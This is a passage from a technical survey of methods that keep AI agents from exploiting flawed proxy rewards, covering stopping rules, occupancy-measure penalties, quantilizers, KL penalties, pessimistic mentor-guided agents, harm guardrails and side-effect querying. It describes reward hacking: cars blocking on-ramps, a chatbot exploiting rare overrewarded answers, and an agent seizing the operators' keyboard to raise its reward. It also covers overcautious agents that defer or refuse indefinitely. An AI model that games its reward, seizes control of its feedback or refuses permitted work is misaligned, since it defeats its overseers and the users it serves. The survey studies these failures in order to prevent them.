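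Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small randomly generated problems, using the true angle. Without the rule, pursuing the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3 percent of their runs. The rule prevented this in every run, but the agent lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. This loss was larger than they expected, and they recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

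They suggest estimating the angle between the proxy and the true reward from the data used to learn the reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward on a sample of cases. Expert judgement could work for diversity, which can be measured with effort. If the experts also overlook an attribute, the estimate will be too small and the robot may stop too late. The angle also grows as the designer leaves out more attributes. If the designer measures two attributes out of a hundred that matter equally and vary on the same scale, the angle is about 82 degrees. The robot then has to stop as soon as its path bends more than 8 degrees away from the proxy, which may happen almost at once when resources are limited.

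## Proofs of safe gain near known behaviour

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true objective, which is hard to justify when nobody has measured the omitted attributes. Developers often have better reason to believe that the proxy tracks what users want while the system follows a single policy they have watched for a long time, such as the habits of human drivers or a company's current ranking of posts. Several proofs use such a reference policy as the baseline, instead of a switched-off agent, and show when the agent can improve on it in the worst case.

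### Measuring the distance from a reference policy

Like Karwowski and colleagues, these proofs describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. These frequencies make up its occupancy measure:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big]$$

The frequencies add up to 1, and a policy's value is the average reward weighted by them. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value under every reward function, including those nobody has thought of.

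Suppose a recommender shows one item per session. In a third of sessions it has to show a public notice, and in the rest it chooses between a quiz and a documentary. The reference policy picks each in half of those sessions, so each kind of item appears in a third of all sessions. If the agent always chose the quiz, the frequencies would be 2/3 for quizzes, 0 for documentaries and 1/3 for notices.

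The chi-squared divergence measures how far the new frequencies are from the old ones. It squares each change, divides by the reference frequency and adds up the results:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a))^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

This is 2/3 for the switch to quizzes. Dividing by the reference frequency gives more weight to changes in behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. Doing something one percentage point more often adds very little if the reference policy does it half the time, but adds 100 if the reference policy does it once in a million steps.

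### A proxy that is right about familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that designers choose a proxy with typical behaviour in mind. Someone who wants short commutes might reward a fleet of autonomous cars for the average speed of traffic, because when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But if the cars optimize average speed, they learn to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

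Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r>0$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Earlier definitions of an acceptable proxy were much stricter, requiring it to be a rescaled copy of the true reward or to stay within a fixed distance of it everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when an agent optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

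Suppose that all attributes matter equally, vary by the same amount and are uncorrelated under the reference policy. Then $r$ is about 0.71 if the proxy counts two of four attributes, and 0.14 if it counts two of a hundred. Competition between attributes lowers $r$ further. If the user cares equally about revenue and well-being, which have a correlation of −0.8, and the proxy is revenue alone, $r$ is only 0.32.

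From this assumption Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain over the reference policy. With both rewards measured in units of their own standard deviation under that policy, and $m$ for the gain in the proxy, the bound is

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(m-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The corresponding training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximizes the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Here $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. Every term on the right side of the bound can be measured except $r$, so a developer who trusts a value of $r$ can check whether the guarantee is positive before replacing the old policy.

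### The adversary's choice of reward

This bound is safe, but it can be lower than the true worst case. Liu and colleagues calculate the worst case exactly using Lagrange multipliers, but splitting everything into two parts gives the same answer more quickly.

Let $Z$ be the proxy, shifted and rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and put the true reward $R$ on the same scale. Since $R$ has a correlation of $r$ with $Z$, it must have the form

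$$R=rZ+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,N$$

where $N$ also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with $Z$. The adversary can choose only $N$, which stands for whatever the user cares about that the proxy does not reflect.

Now let $h=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}-1$ be the relative change in how often each thing happens. In the recommender, $h$ is +1 for quizzes, −1 for documentaries and 0 for notices. The user's gain is the average of $hR$ under the reference policy. Split $h$ in the same way, into $mZ$ and a remainder $g$ that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The average of $h^2$ is $\chi^2$, which leaves $\chi^2-m^2$ for the average of $g^2$. The user's gain is then

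$$rm+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[gN]$$

The adversary makes the last term as negative as possible by pointing $N$ in exactly the opposite direction to $g$. What remains is the guaranteed gain:

$$G(\pi)=rm-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$$

Liu and colleagues' objective multiplies this quantity by the true reward's standard deviation and adds the true reward's average. Both are constants, so they don't affect which policy is best. Every candidate reward has the same average under the reference policy, so the candidate that gives a policy its worst outcome also gives it its worst gain over the baseline.

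The penalty applies only to the part of the change that the proxy does not explain. ORPO penalizes the whole change, so its bound is weaker. If the agent changes its behaviour only in the proxy's direction and $r=0.5$, the exact guarantee is 0.5 per unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, while the ORPO bound is 0.27.

### When the rule stays put

Maxmin leaves the reference policy only for one with $G(\pi)>0$. (The threshold below and the worked numbers are original algebra from the published formulas.) Let $c$ be the correlation, under the reference policy, between the proxy and the relative change $h$. Then $m=c\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and

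$$G(\pi)=\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\Big(rc-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-c^2)}\Big)$$

For a positive $c$, squaring both terms in the bracket shows that the guarantee is positive exactly when

$$r^2+c^2>1$$

The ORPO bound becomes positive at the same point. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues is based on the same condition, which requires the two angles with cosines $r$ and $c$ to add up to less than 90 degrees.

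At $r=0.9$, $c$ must exceed 0.44. At $r=0.4$, it must exceed 0.92, so almost all of the change in behaviour must be in the direction the proxy rewards. At $r=0$, no policy has a positive guarantee, and the agent has no reason to leave the reference policy. Liu and colleagues trained agents with $r$ from 0.3 to 0.9.

The recommender example shows the risk the rule guards against. Its numbers come from a proof by Laidlaw and colleagues that, for any $r$ between 0 and 1, their bound can stay at or below zero even when some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward. In this example $r=0.5$, and exactly two true reward functions have the required average, spread and correlation.

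| | Quiz | Documentary | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| First possible user | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second possible user | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first user prefers quizzes to documentaries, and the second prefers documentaries. Showing more of either makes one user worse off, so under maxmin the agent keeps the present mix. Under minimax regret, the agent would show the quiz in two-thirds of the sessions where it has a choice, because the first user has more to gain from quizzes than the second has to lose.

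A correlation of 0.5 tells us little about the agent's only choice because it can come from differences the agent doesn't control. For the second user, the proxy correctly values notices below the rest, which is enough to make the overall correlation positive, but the agent can't do anything about notices. More generally, suppose an agent controls what it does in each situation but not which situations arise, and the reference policy sometimes takes each of the available actions. Then the highest $c^2$ the agent can reach is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from its own choices. That share is a quarter for the recommender, so $r^2$ must exceed three-quarters before the agent moves away from the reference policy.

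A chatbot similarly doesn't choose its users' questions. If 60 percent of the variance in its proxy reward comes from some questions being easier than others, the rule requires $r$ to exceed 0.77. Designers can avoid this problem by comparing the proxy with the true reward only among different answers to the same question. If that correlation is positive, an agent that chooses freely among familiar answers can make $c$ equal to 1, and some improvement is always safe. A correlation of 0.5 measured this way is therefore enough, while an overall correlation of 0.5 would be too low in this example.

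The rule also switches abruptly as $r$ changes. Going twice as far in the same direction doubles the guaranteed gain or loss, so maxmin never recommends a small step when a larger one in that direction is possible. At $r=0.86$ the recommender keeps its present mix, and at $r=0.87$ it replaces every documentary with a quiz. The guarantee still holds if the actual correlation is higher than assumed, but the user may lose if it is lower. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value of $r$. Expert ratings could help, but overlooked attributes pose the same risk here as in estimating the angle for the stopping rule.

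### Situations the reference policy never visits

Suppose the recommender could also show a hoax, which the reference policy never does. The average, the spread and the correlation all concern items that the reference policy shows, so they put no limit on how harmful the hoax might be. Any policy with a positive chance of showing the hoax therefore has an unlimited worst-case loss.

The limit on how bad a hoax can be rises gradually as hoaxes become rarer under the reference policy. If the policy shows a hoax in one session in a million, the hoax can be at most about 1,000 standard deviations worse than average, because anything worse would by itself push the spread above its fixed value. At one session in a trillion, the limit is a million standard deviations, and if the policy never shows a hoax, there is no limit.

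The unlimited penalty offers some protection against unforeseen attributes. The designer doesn't have to list lava as a hazard, because an agent whose reference policy never enters lava will avoid it anyway. If the designer overlooks an attribute that varies under the reference policy, its effect is part of the true reward, and the guarantee covers it as long as $r$ is right.

The agent can therefore improve only on a reference policy whose behaviour varies. If the reference policy always takes the same action in each state, an agent that takes a different one does something the reference policy never does, so it has to copy the reference policy exactly, even if the proxy matches the true reward perfectly on everything seen so far. In the extreme case, the reference policy is to stay off. Every action is then unfamiliar, and maxmin leaves the agent off, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's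 proof. Human drivers are a more useful reference because they sometimes speed up, brake or change lanes in much the same situation.

Liu and colleagues also consider a smaller uncertainty set, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and no weight is negative. Suppose the recommender's users care only about revenue and brevity, and prefer more of each. Quizzes and notices score 1 for brevity, and documentaries score −2. At $r=0.5$, only the first user in the table, who weights revenue and brevity equally, remains possible, so the agent can safely switch to quizzes. If the familiar situations also vary enough in every feature, they limit the size of the weights, so even an unfamiliar item has a bounded worst value.

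The protection then depends on how good the list of features is. A hoax may score well on both revenue and brevity, and an agent that considers only those two features would have no reason to avoid it. Adding structure removes the agent's caution about unfamiliar things, including those that warranted caution.

### Penalties on actions alone

Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, based on the difference between how likely the trained model and the original model are to give each answer. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each question, this is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures, because the answer has no effect on the next question. The two penalties can differ greatly when an agent takes many steps.

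Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a system that controls an insulin pump, with a proxy that counts the cost of insulin. At each step the agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy would. No single dose looks unusual, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. Small differences per step can add up quickly. If the reference policy has a 0.1 percent chance per step of doing something irreversible and the agent has a 1 percent chance, their action probabilities are always within one percentage point of each other. After 100 steps, the chance that it has happened is about 10 percent under the reference policy and 63 percent under the agent.

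They prove that no penalty on the difference in actions can guarantee an improvement in general. For almost any way of measuring and scaling that difference, some environment has a correlated proxy and a policy that raises the penalized objective while lowering the true reward. They expect the distinction to matter more as developers train language models for long conversations and tool use.

### Quantilizers

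If the omitted attributes can only make outcomes worse, a simpler method, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, works without any assumption about correlation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market. An agent that maximizes profit does not consider whether it causes a market crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a reference policy by expected profit, keeps the top share $q$, and picks one at random in proportion to how often the reference policy takes it.

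Actions in the top share become $1/q$ times as likely as before, and the others drop out. For any hidden cost $k(a)$ that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_q[k]=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{top }q}\mu_{\text{ref}}(a)\,k(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[k]$$

With $q=0.1$, the expected cost is at most ten times the expected cost under the reference policy. Suppose one in a million of the strategies human traders use would cause a crash costing \$1 billion, for an expected cost of \$1,000. If all of those strategies rank in the top tenth for profit, the quantilizer uses one of them one time in 100,000, for an expected cost of \$10,000. The user is therefore sure to gain only if the extra profit exceeds \$9,000.

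To see how to choose $q$, suppose also that the profits of the human strategies are spread evenly between \$0 and \$50,000.

| Share $q$ | Expected extra profit | Worst extra cost | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 |
| 0.2 | \$20,000 | \$4,000 | \$16,000 |
| 0.1 | \$22,500 | \$9,000 | \$13,500 |
| 0.04 | \$24,000 | \$24,000 | \$0 |
| 0.01 | \$24,750 | \$99,000 | −\$74,250 |

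The best choice here is 0.2, because being more selective adds little profit and multiplies the possible cost. The agent should keep to the reference policy only if the expected hidden cost of the human strategies is at least \$25,000, which is what those strategies earn on average.

A quantilizer is a maxmin policy. If the user knows only the average hidden cost under the reference policy, the worst case puts all of that cost on the action whose frequency has risen by the largest factor. The agent should therefore limit that factor and, within the limit, give as much weight as possible to the most profitable actions, as a quantilizer does. *When to use quantilization* likewise reports that quantilizers have the best lower bound when the hidden part of the reward is never positive. It defends relying on the reference policy by arguing that a teacher may forget some failures but should not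 leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

The guarantee gets weaker if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. With $q=0.1$, six decisions can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it is under the base policy. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids this by quantilizing over whole policies in a Markov decision process, using a penalty term in the reward. It gives an algorithm that finds such a policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

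Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers as one way to limit optimization pressure. The $1/q$ bound limits a quantilizer's risk only to a multiple of the reference policy's risk. If human traders already carry a serious risk of a crash, ten times that risk, which the bound allows at $q = 0.1$, may be intolerable. The bound also doesn't cover hidden benefits that are lost when the quantilizer drops the least profitable strategies, such as a service those strategies provide to other investors.

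### Penalties as imagined adversaries

Chi-squared penalties and quantilizers both arise from planning against a worst case. The same is true of the penalty that Marklund and colleagues use in Goldilocks' Law, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also the standard penalty in training language models. It averages, over the agent's new behaviour, the logarithm of how many times likelier each option has become. For a new mix $P$, a starting mix $P_0$, a proxy $\tilde R$ and optimization pressure $\lambda$, a standard identity gives

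$$\mathbb{E}_P[\tilde R]-\frac{1}{\lambda}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|P_0)\;=\min_{\Delta:\ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[e^{\lambda\Delta}]\,\le\,1}\mathbb{E}_P[\tilde R-\Delta]$$

On the right, an adversary subtracts an amount $\Delta$ from the reward of each option, within a budget that depends on how common the option is under the starting mix. The worst choice for the agent is $\Delta=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(P/P_0)$, which takes most from the options whose probability has risen most. With $\lambda=1$, an option that has become twice as likely loses 0.69, and one ten times as likely loses 2.3. At the agent's best mix, all the options are worth the same after the subtraction, so the agent gains nothing by shifting further.

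Husain and colleagues (2021) and Brekelmans and colleagues (2022) established this equivalence between penalizing divergence from a reference policy and planning against an adversary who perturbs the rewards. Liu and colleagues describe related results for other penalties, most of which let the adversary lower the reward in each state separately. A correlation constraint makes the rule less conservative because the adversary must preserve the rewards' overall correlation with the proxy, and so cannot make every state as bad as possible at once.

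An agent with a KL penalty doesn't stay at the reference policy as one with Liu and colleagues' objective can. For a small change in behaviour, the proxy gain grows with the size of the change and the KL penalty with its square, so some small step always looks worthwhile if the proxy can rise at all. But the identity guarantees a level of reward, and the reference policy might have earned more than the proxy indicated. If the proxy's error has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference policy, the guaranteed gain over that policy is

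$$\text{proxy gain}-\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

For small changes, $2D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about the same as $\chi^2$, so this is again a square-root penalty. To guarantee an improvement over the reference policy, a change must therefore meet a threshold like the earlier one, and some small steps the KL-penalized agent takes would fail to meet it.

### Errors with heavy tails

The KL guarantee also depends on large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they grow, the average of $e^{\lambda\Delta}$ is infinite for every $\lambda > 0$, and the adversary's budget no longer covers the actual error.

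Suppose a few very rare chatbot answers receive a huge proxy reward they don't deserve. The table shows two such flaws and what happens when the agent occasionally exploits each one. Rewards are in units of the proxy's typical spread.

| Reference frequency | Undeserved reward | New frequency | Proxy gain | KL divergence | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.08 | 10 |
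| 1 in a trillion | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 |

The second flaw raises the proxy reward a hundred times as much as the first, with a quarter of the KL divergence. If the tail continues in this way, the agent can raise its proxy reward without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. The user then gets nearly the same answers as the reference policy would give, plus an occasional one that could be anything from nonsense to something dangerous. A KL penalty no longer ensures that a high proxy reward reflects any real improvement. Cross and colleagues credit Kwa and colleagues (2024) with identifying conditions under which this failure, known as catastrophic Goodhart, is likely in language models trained on human feedback.

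The chi-squared penalty grows as fast as the false gain in both rows. It depends on how many times more likely an answer has become, whereas the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio. It remains valid as long as the errors have a finite variance. To apply it, though, a developer has to know how often the reference policy gives very rare answers. A sample of a million answers can't distinguish an answer with a one-in-a-trillion probability from one that never occurs. A developer can keep the guarantee by treating every answer missing from the sample as one the policy never gives, but this also rules out all the harmless answers that the sample missed.

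## Proofs for agents that can learn or ask

An agent that stays close to a reference policy treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous for as long as it runs, even when a single question would show that one of them is harmless. If the agent can gather information, it can investigate an unfamiliar action instead of only taking or avoiding it.

### When maxmin follows a signal

Suppose an agent serves one of two possible users, A and B, and doesn't know which. One option is worth 5 to A and nothing to B, another is worth 5 to B and nothing to A, and a compromise is worth 3 to either. With no further information, a maxmin agent picks the compromise. Now suppose the agent will first receive a signal, such as a remark by the user, that identifies the right user 75 percent of the time. Following the signal is worth 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 on average, whichever user it serves, so the agent prefers this to the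 compromise. It needs to know how reliable the signal is, but not how probable each user is.

Any signal that is right more than 60 percent of the time would be good enough here. In the earlier re-ranking example, the maxmin agent ignored a trial that was right 99 times in 100, because doing nothing was already the best choice in one of the possible states and any mistake would make the agent worse off in that state. In the example with A and B, by contrast, the compromise is nobody's first choice. If we add a user C who values the compromise at 3 and the other two options at 0, the agent goes back to the compromise if the signal can mistake C for A or B, even rarely.

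The agent achieves the value of 3.75 only if it makes its plan before the signal arrives. If it plans again afterwards, both users are still possible and the option that suits A is still worth nothing to B, so maxmin picks the compromise again. The same thing happens if the designers put the signal into the agent's starting knowledge. They have a good reason to tell the agent everything they know, because a guarantee that no possible user loses on average holds only relative to the agent's information. For example, an agent that doesn't know a bridge is closed may adopt a plan that its designers know will fail. But the more the agent knows at the start, the less its later observations may reveal about what the user wants.

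### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent can learn if it assigns probabilities to possibilities and ignores those that the evidence has made implausible. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent of this kind. The agent has a list of world-models. Each model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive after any sequence of actions, so it covers both how the world works and what earns reward. The agent gives each model a prior probability and updates that probability by Bayes' rule.

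At each step the agent ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a chosen number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. These models form the set $\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}$. The agent then applies maxmin to this set alone:

$$\pi_t^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}}V_\nu^{\pi}(h_{<t})$$

Here $V_\nu^{\pi}(h_{<t})$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$, given everything that has happened so far.

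As an invented example, suppose a recommender has three models with probabilities of 90, 7 and 3 percent. A new ranking is worth 0.8 under the first, 0.6 under the second and 0 under the third, while the current ranking is worth 0.5 under all three.

| $\beta$ | Models that count | Worst value of the new ranking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | first | 0.8 | new ranking |
| 0.95 | first and second | 0.6 | new ranking |
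| 0.99 | all three | 0 | present ranking |

If evidence later reduces the third model's probability to less than 1 percent, the agent adopts the new ranking even at $\beta=0.99$.

That evidence may never arrive, though, because pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, who can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

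### What the two theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance that the agent hands over control falls to zero. Despite its pessimism, the agent can also do better than the mentor rather than just copy it. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

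Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, so that only an action by the mentor could do so, is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ comes from the proof. Imagine a world exactly like the real one until $E$ happens, after which all reward stops forever. Nothing the agent observes before $E$ can distinguish this world from the real one, so the probability of the imagined world stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true model's probability. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always takes the imagined world into account. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either picks something else or defers to the mentor.

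To keep the chance of failure below $\delta$, the designer can set $\beta$ to $1-\delta\,c_E\,w(\mu)$. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$ are both 0.001, $\beta$ is 0.99999999. If the mentor acts alone for a while first, and the true model's probability $w(\mu)$ rises to 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.999995 is enough.

The designers need only a limit on how much computation it takes to tell, from the agent's history and next action, whether $E$ is happening. They don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, so the theorem is one of the few that cover unforeseen attributes such as lava. It also covers harm that nobody would notice at the time, if some program within the limit could detect it from the history.

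The protection has a drawback, because every action is unprecedented under some description. For example, the agent has never taken a thousandth step before, and in one imagined world all reward stops at the thousandth step. If $\beta$ is high enough to include that world, every option is worth zero when the step arrives, and the mentor has to choose. The next real reward rules that world out, but there are similar worlds for other steps. Raising $\beta$ includes more of them, so the agent has more occasions to defer.

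### What the agent must already have in mind

Both theorems assume that the true world is on the agent's list, and the performance theorem also assumes that the mentor's true policy is on the list of possible mentors. Another assumption is that actual rewards always stay above a fixed positive level, since otherwise the agent might keep finding that its worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter's assumption that the true world is on the agent's list is nearly harmless if the list includes every world a computer could simulate, but then no computer could run the agent. A practical list would be much shorter and might omit the true world. If every model on a recommender's list treats people's moods as fixed, none predicts that a ranking could wear people down, so planning for the worst of those models doesn't protect against it.

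The performance theorem also doesn't bound how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen (posting on the AI Alignment Forum as michaelcohen, 2020) acknowledges that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. In a reply, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah worries that such an agent might always defer. The theorem rules out permanent deference for any $\beta$ below 1, but a guarantee about the limit would be of little use to people whose agent deferred for the first hundred years.

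Cohen also argues informally that even moderate pessimism would help with flawed rewards. Suppose operators reward the agent by typing numbers on a keyboard. The agent may have one model in which reward depends on how satisfied the operators are and another in which it depends only on which keys someone presses. Under the second model, seizing the keyboard would bring high reward. But if the agent also considers the first model, the worst-case value of seizing the keyboard is low, because the operators would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter say that this argument isn't conclusive, and it works only if the first model is plausible enough for the agent to include it in the worst case.

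### Limiting harm without planning for it

Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic about everything that affects its reward. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies pessimism only to the probability of harm. Its method is a guardrail that checks each action another system proposes and blocks it if the risk is too high.

They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote may overrule that member, but if the committee uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, it can't underestimate the true risk. To keep implausible theories from setting the estimate, the guardrail drops any theory whose probability is less than a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's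 prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest estimate among the remaining theories never falls below the true risk.

Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated machine with ten levers, which the agent could pull up to 25 times. Each lever had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features added to the reward. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold, so the levers with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 runs, a guardrail with $\alpha$ near 1 rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ near 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward.

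The guarantee makes the guardrail very cautious here because there are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally probable at the start. A 95 percent guarantee therefore requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. At that setting, every list counts on the first pull, including the one that makes a given lever as rewarding, and therefore as dangerous, as possible. If the guardrail blocks all ten levers, the run ends before the agent has learned anything.

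The permitted risk per action can also understate the total risk. Even a guardrail that used the true theory let through many explosions when it allowed a 10 percent risk per action, since 25 actions at that risk carry a combined risk of about 93 percent.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some theories may label harmless actions harmful and still fit the data, however much there is. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help. Their method also needs data that carry information about harm. They leave how to produce such data to later work, though this may be the hardest part when an attribute has been omitted.

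### Choosing which question to ask

Sometimes the agent needs only a yes or a no, rather than a mentor who takes over the whole decision. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) consider a robot that has to cross a building and turn off a switch. The user has said that the robot may change some features of the building and must leave others alone, but has said nothing about the rest. The robot treats these unmentioned features as forbidden until the user says otherwise. It looks for the best policy that changes only permitted features, so the policy is safe whatever the user would have said about the unmentioned ones.

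In one of their examples, the quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The alternatives all require opening a door, and the faster ones also require moving one of two boxes. There is also a third box and another door, but the robot would not choose a route involving either, whatever the user allowed, so asking about them would waste time. To find the features worth asking about, the robot plans as though it were allowed to change everything, notes what the best plan changes, forbids some of those changes and plans again. It repeats this until no new features appear.

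Suppose the robot may ask only one question, covering at most $k$ features. Maxmin can't help it choose, because in the worst case the user forbids everything, and then no question is better than asking nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore use minimax regret, which compares each question with the best question the robot could have asked instead. As an invented example, suppose a long but safe detour is worth 0, the carpet route 10 and the door route 8, with $k=1$. Under minimax regret, the robot asks about the carpet, because the largest regret for that question is 8, which occurs if the user would have allowed only the door. The largest regret for asking about the door is 10, which occurs if the user would have allowed only the carpet.

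This robot plans by a strict worst-case rule and uses regret only to choose its question. A badly chosen question may therefore waste an opportunity, but it can't lead the robot to make a forbidden change.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Walking on a carpet carried no penalty and walking elsewhere carried a random one, so the robot wanted to use the carpets but didn't know which ones it was allowed to dirty. They scored each question from 0, for the smallest possible maximum regret, to 1, for a question that taught the robot nothing. Their algorithm matched an exhaustive search in every case and took less time. They also compared it with random questions and with a quicker rule that adds carpets to the question greedily. Its advantage over both was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When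 the robot could ask about only one or two, the greedy rule often did just as well. The scores are relative, so they don't measure how much travel the answers saved.

### When there is no safe way to begin

The grid always had a carpet-free route along its edge, so the robot could reach the switch without asking. In the building with the carpet, door and boxes, every route to the switch changes something the user hasn't mentioned, so a robot that isn't allowed to ask can only stay where it is. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) call this "trivially safe" in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* and don't accept it as a solution.

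The robot instead asks one question at a time until it finds a permitted route or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user that it can't reach the goal safely. Here the robot does use the probability of each answer, to try to keep the expected number of questions low.

The order of the questions affects how many the agent needs to ask. In their example, both routes to the switch require changing feature 1, while one also requires feature 2 and the other feature 3. The chance of permission is 50 percent for feature 1 and 60 percent for each of the others. Starting with feature 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal blocks both routes and no more questions are needed. Starting with feature 2 or 3 takes 2.24, even though permission is more likely for those features.

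A robot that never asks stays put because the user might object, whereas one that has finished asking stays put because the user has refused permission for something that every route requires.

### How much help is enough

An agent that works for years can't ask about everything, so it has to stay safe while asking few questions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a long series of situations, each with some chance of catastrophe. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but never sees how dangerous its own choices are. The goal is for it to be almost as safe as the mentor over the whole series, while the share of situations in which it asks falls to zero.

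They first prove that this is impossible in general. For any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The proof divides the situations into many small regions and chooses the safe action in each independently, so advice about one region gives no information about the others. For example, with 10,000 regions, a million situations and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 regions and makes roughly 450,000 wrong guesses. Even if each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. Asking once in every region would solve this problem, but the theorem also covers harder problems with more regions.

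Success becomes possible under two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies simple enough for ordinary learning methods, and advice must carry over between similar situations. The agent then keeps mistakes rare by following whichever candidate policies have best matched the mentor so far, with occasional random checks. It keeps each mistake small by also asking the mentor whenever the current situation is too different from every case in which the mentor took the proposed action.

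The agent never uses the danger levels, so the guarantee holds for every pattern of danger under which the mentor's advice carries over. It therefore protects omitted attributes without anyone having to list them, provided the mentor's choices take them into account.

The number of questions depends heavily on how many dimensions it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound for a million situations is about 100,000 questions with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten. An agent may need fewer questions than this, but the bound does not guarantee that a mentor overseeing a complicated system will soon have few questions to answer.

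*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) later extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It begins with an agent that must choose between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the agent can't tell the doors apart, no method can guarantee a good result. The paper proves that if the agent has a mentor, and under assumptions similar to before, its average shortfall per step goes to zero while its questions become rare, even if some mistakes are permanent and no situation ever repeats exactly.

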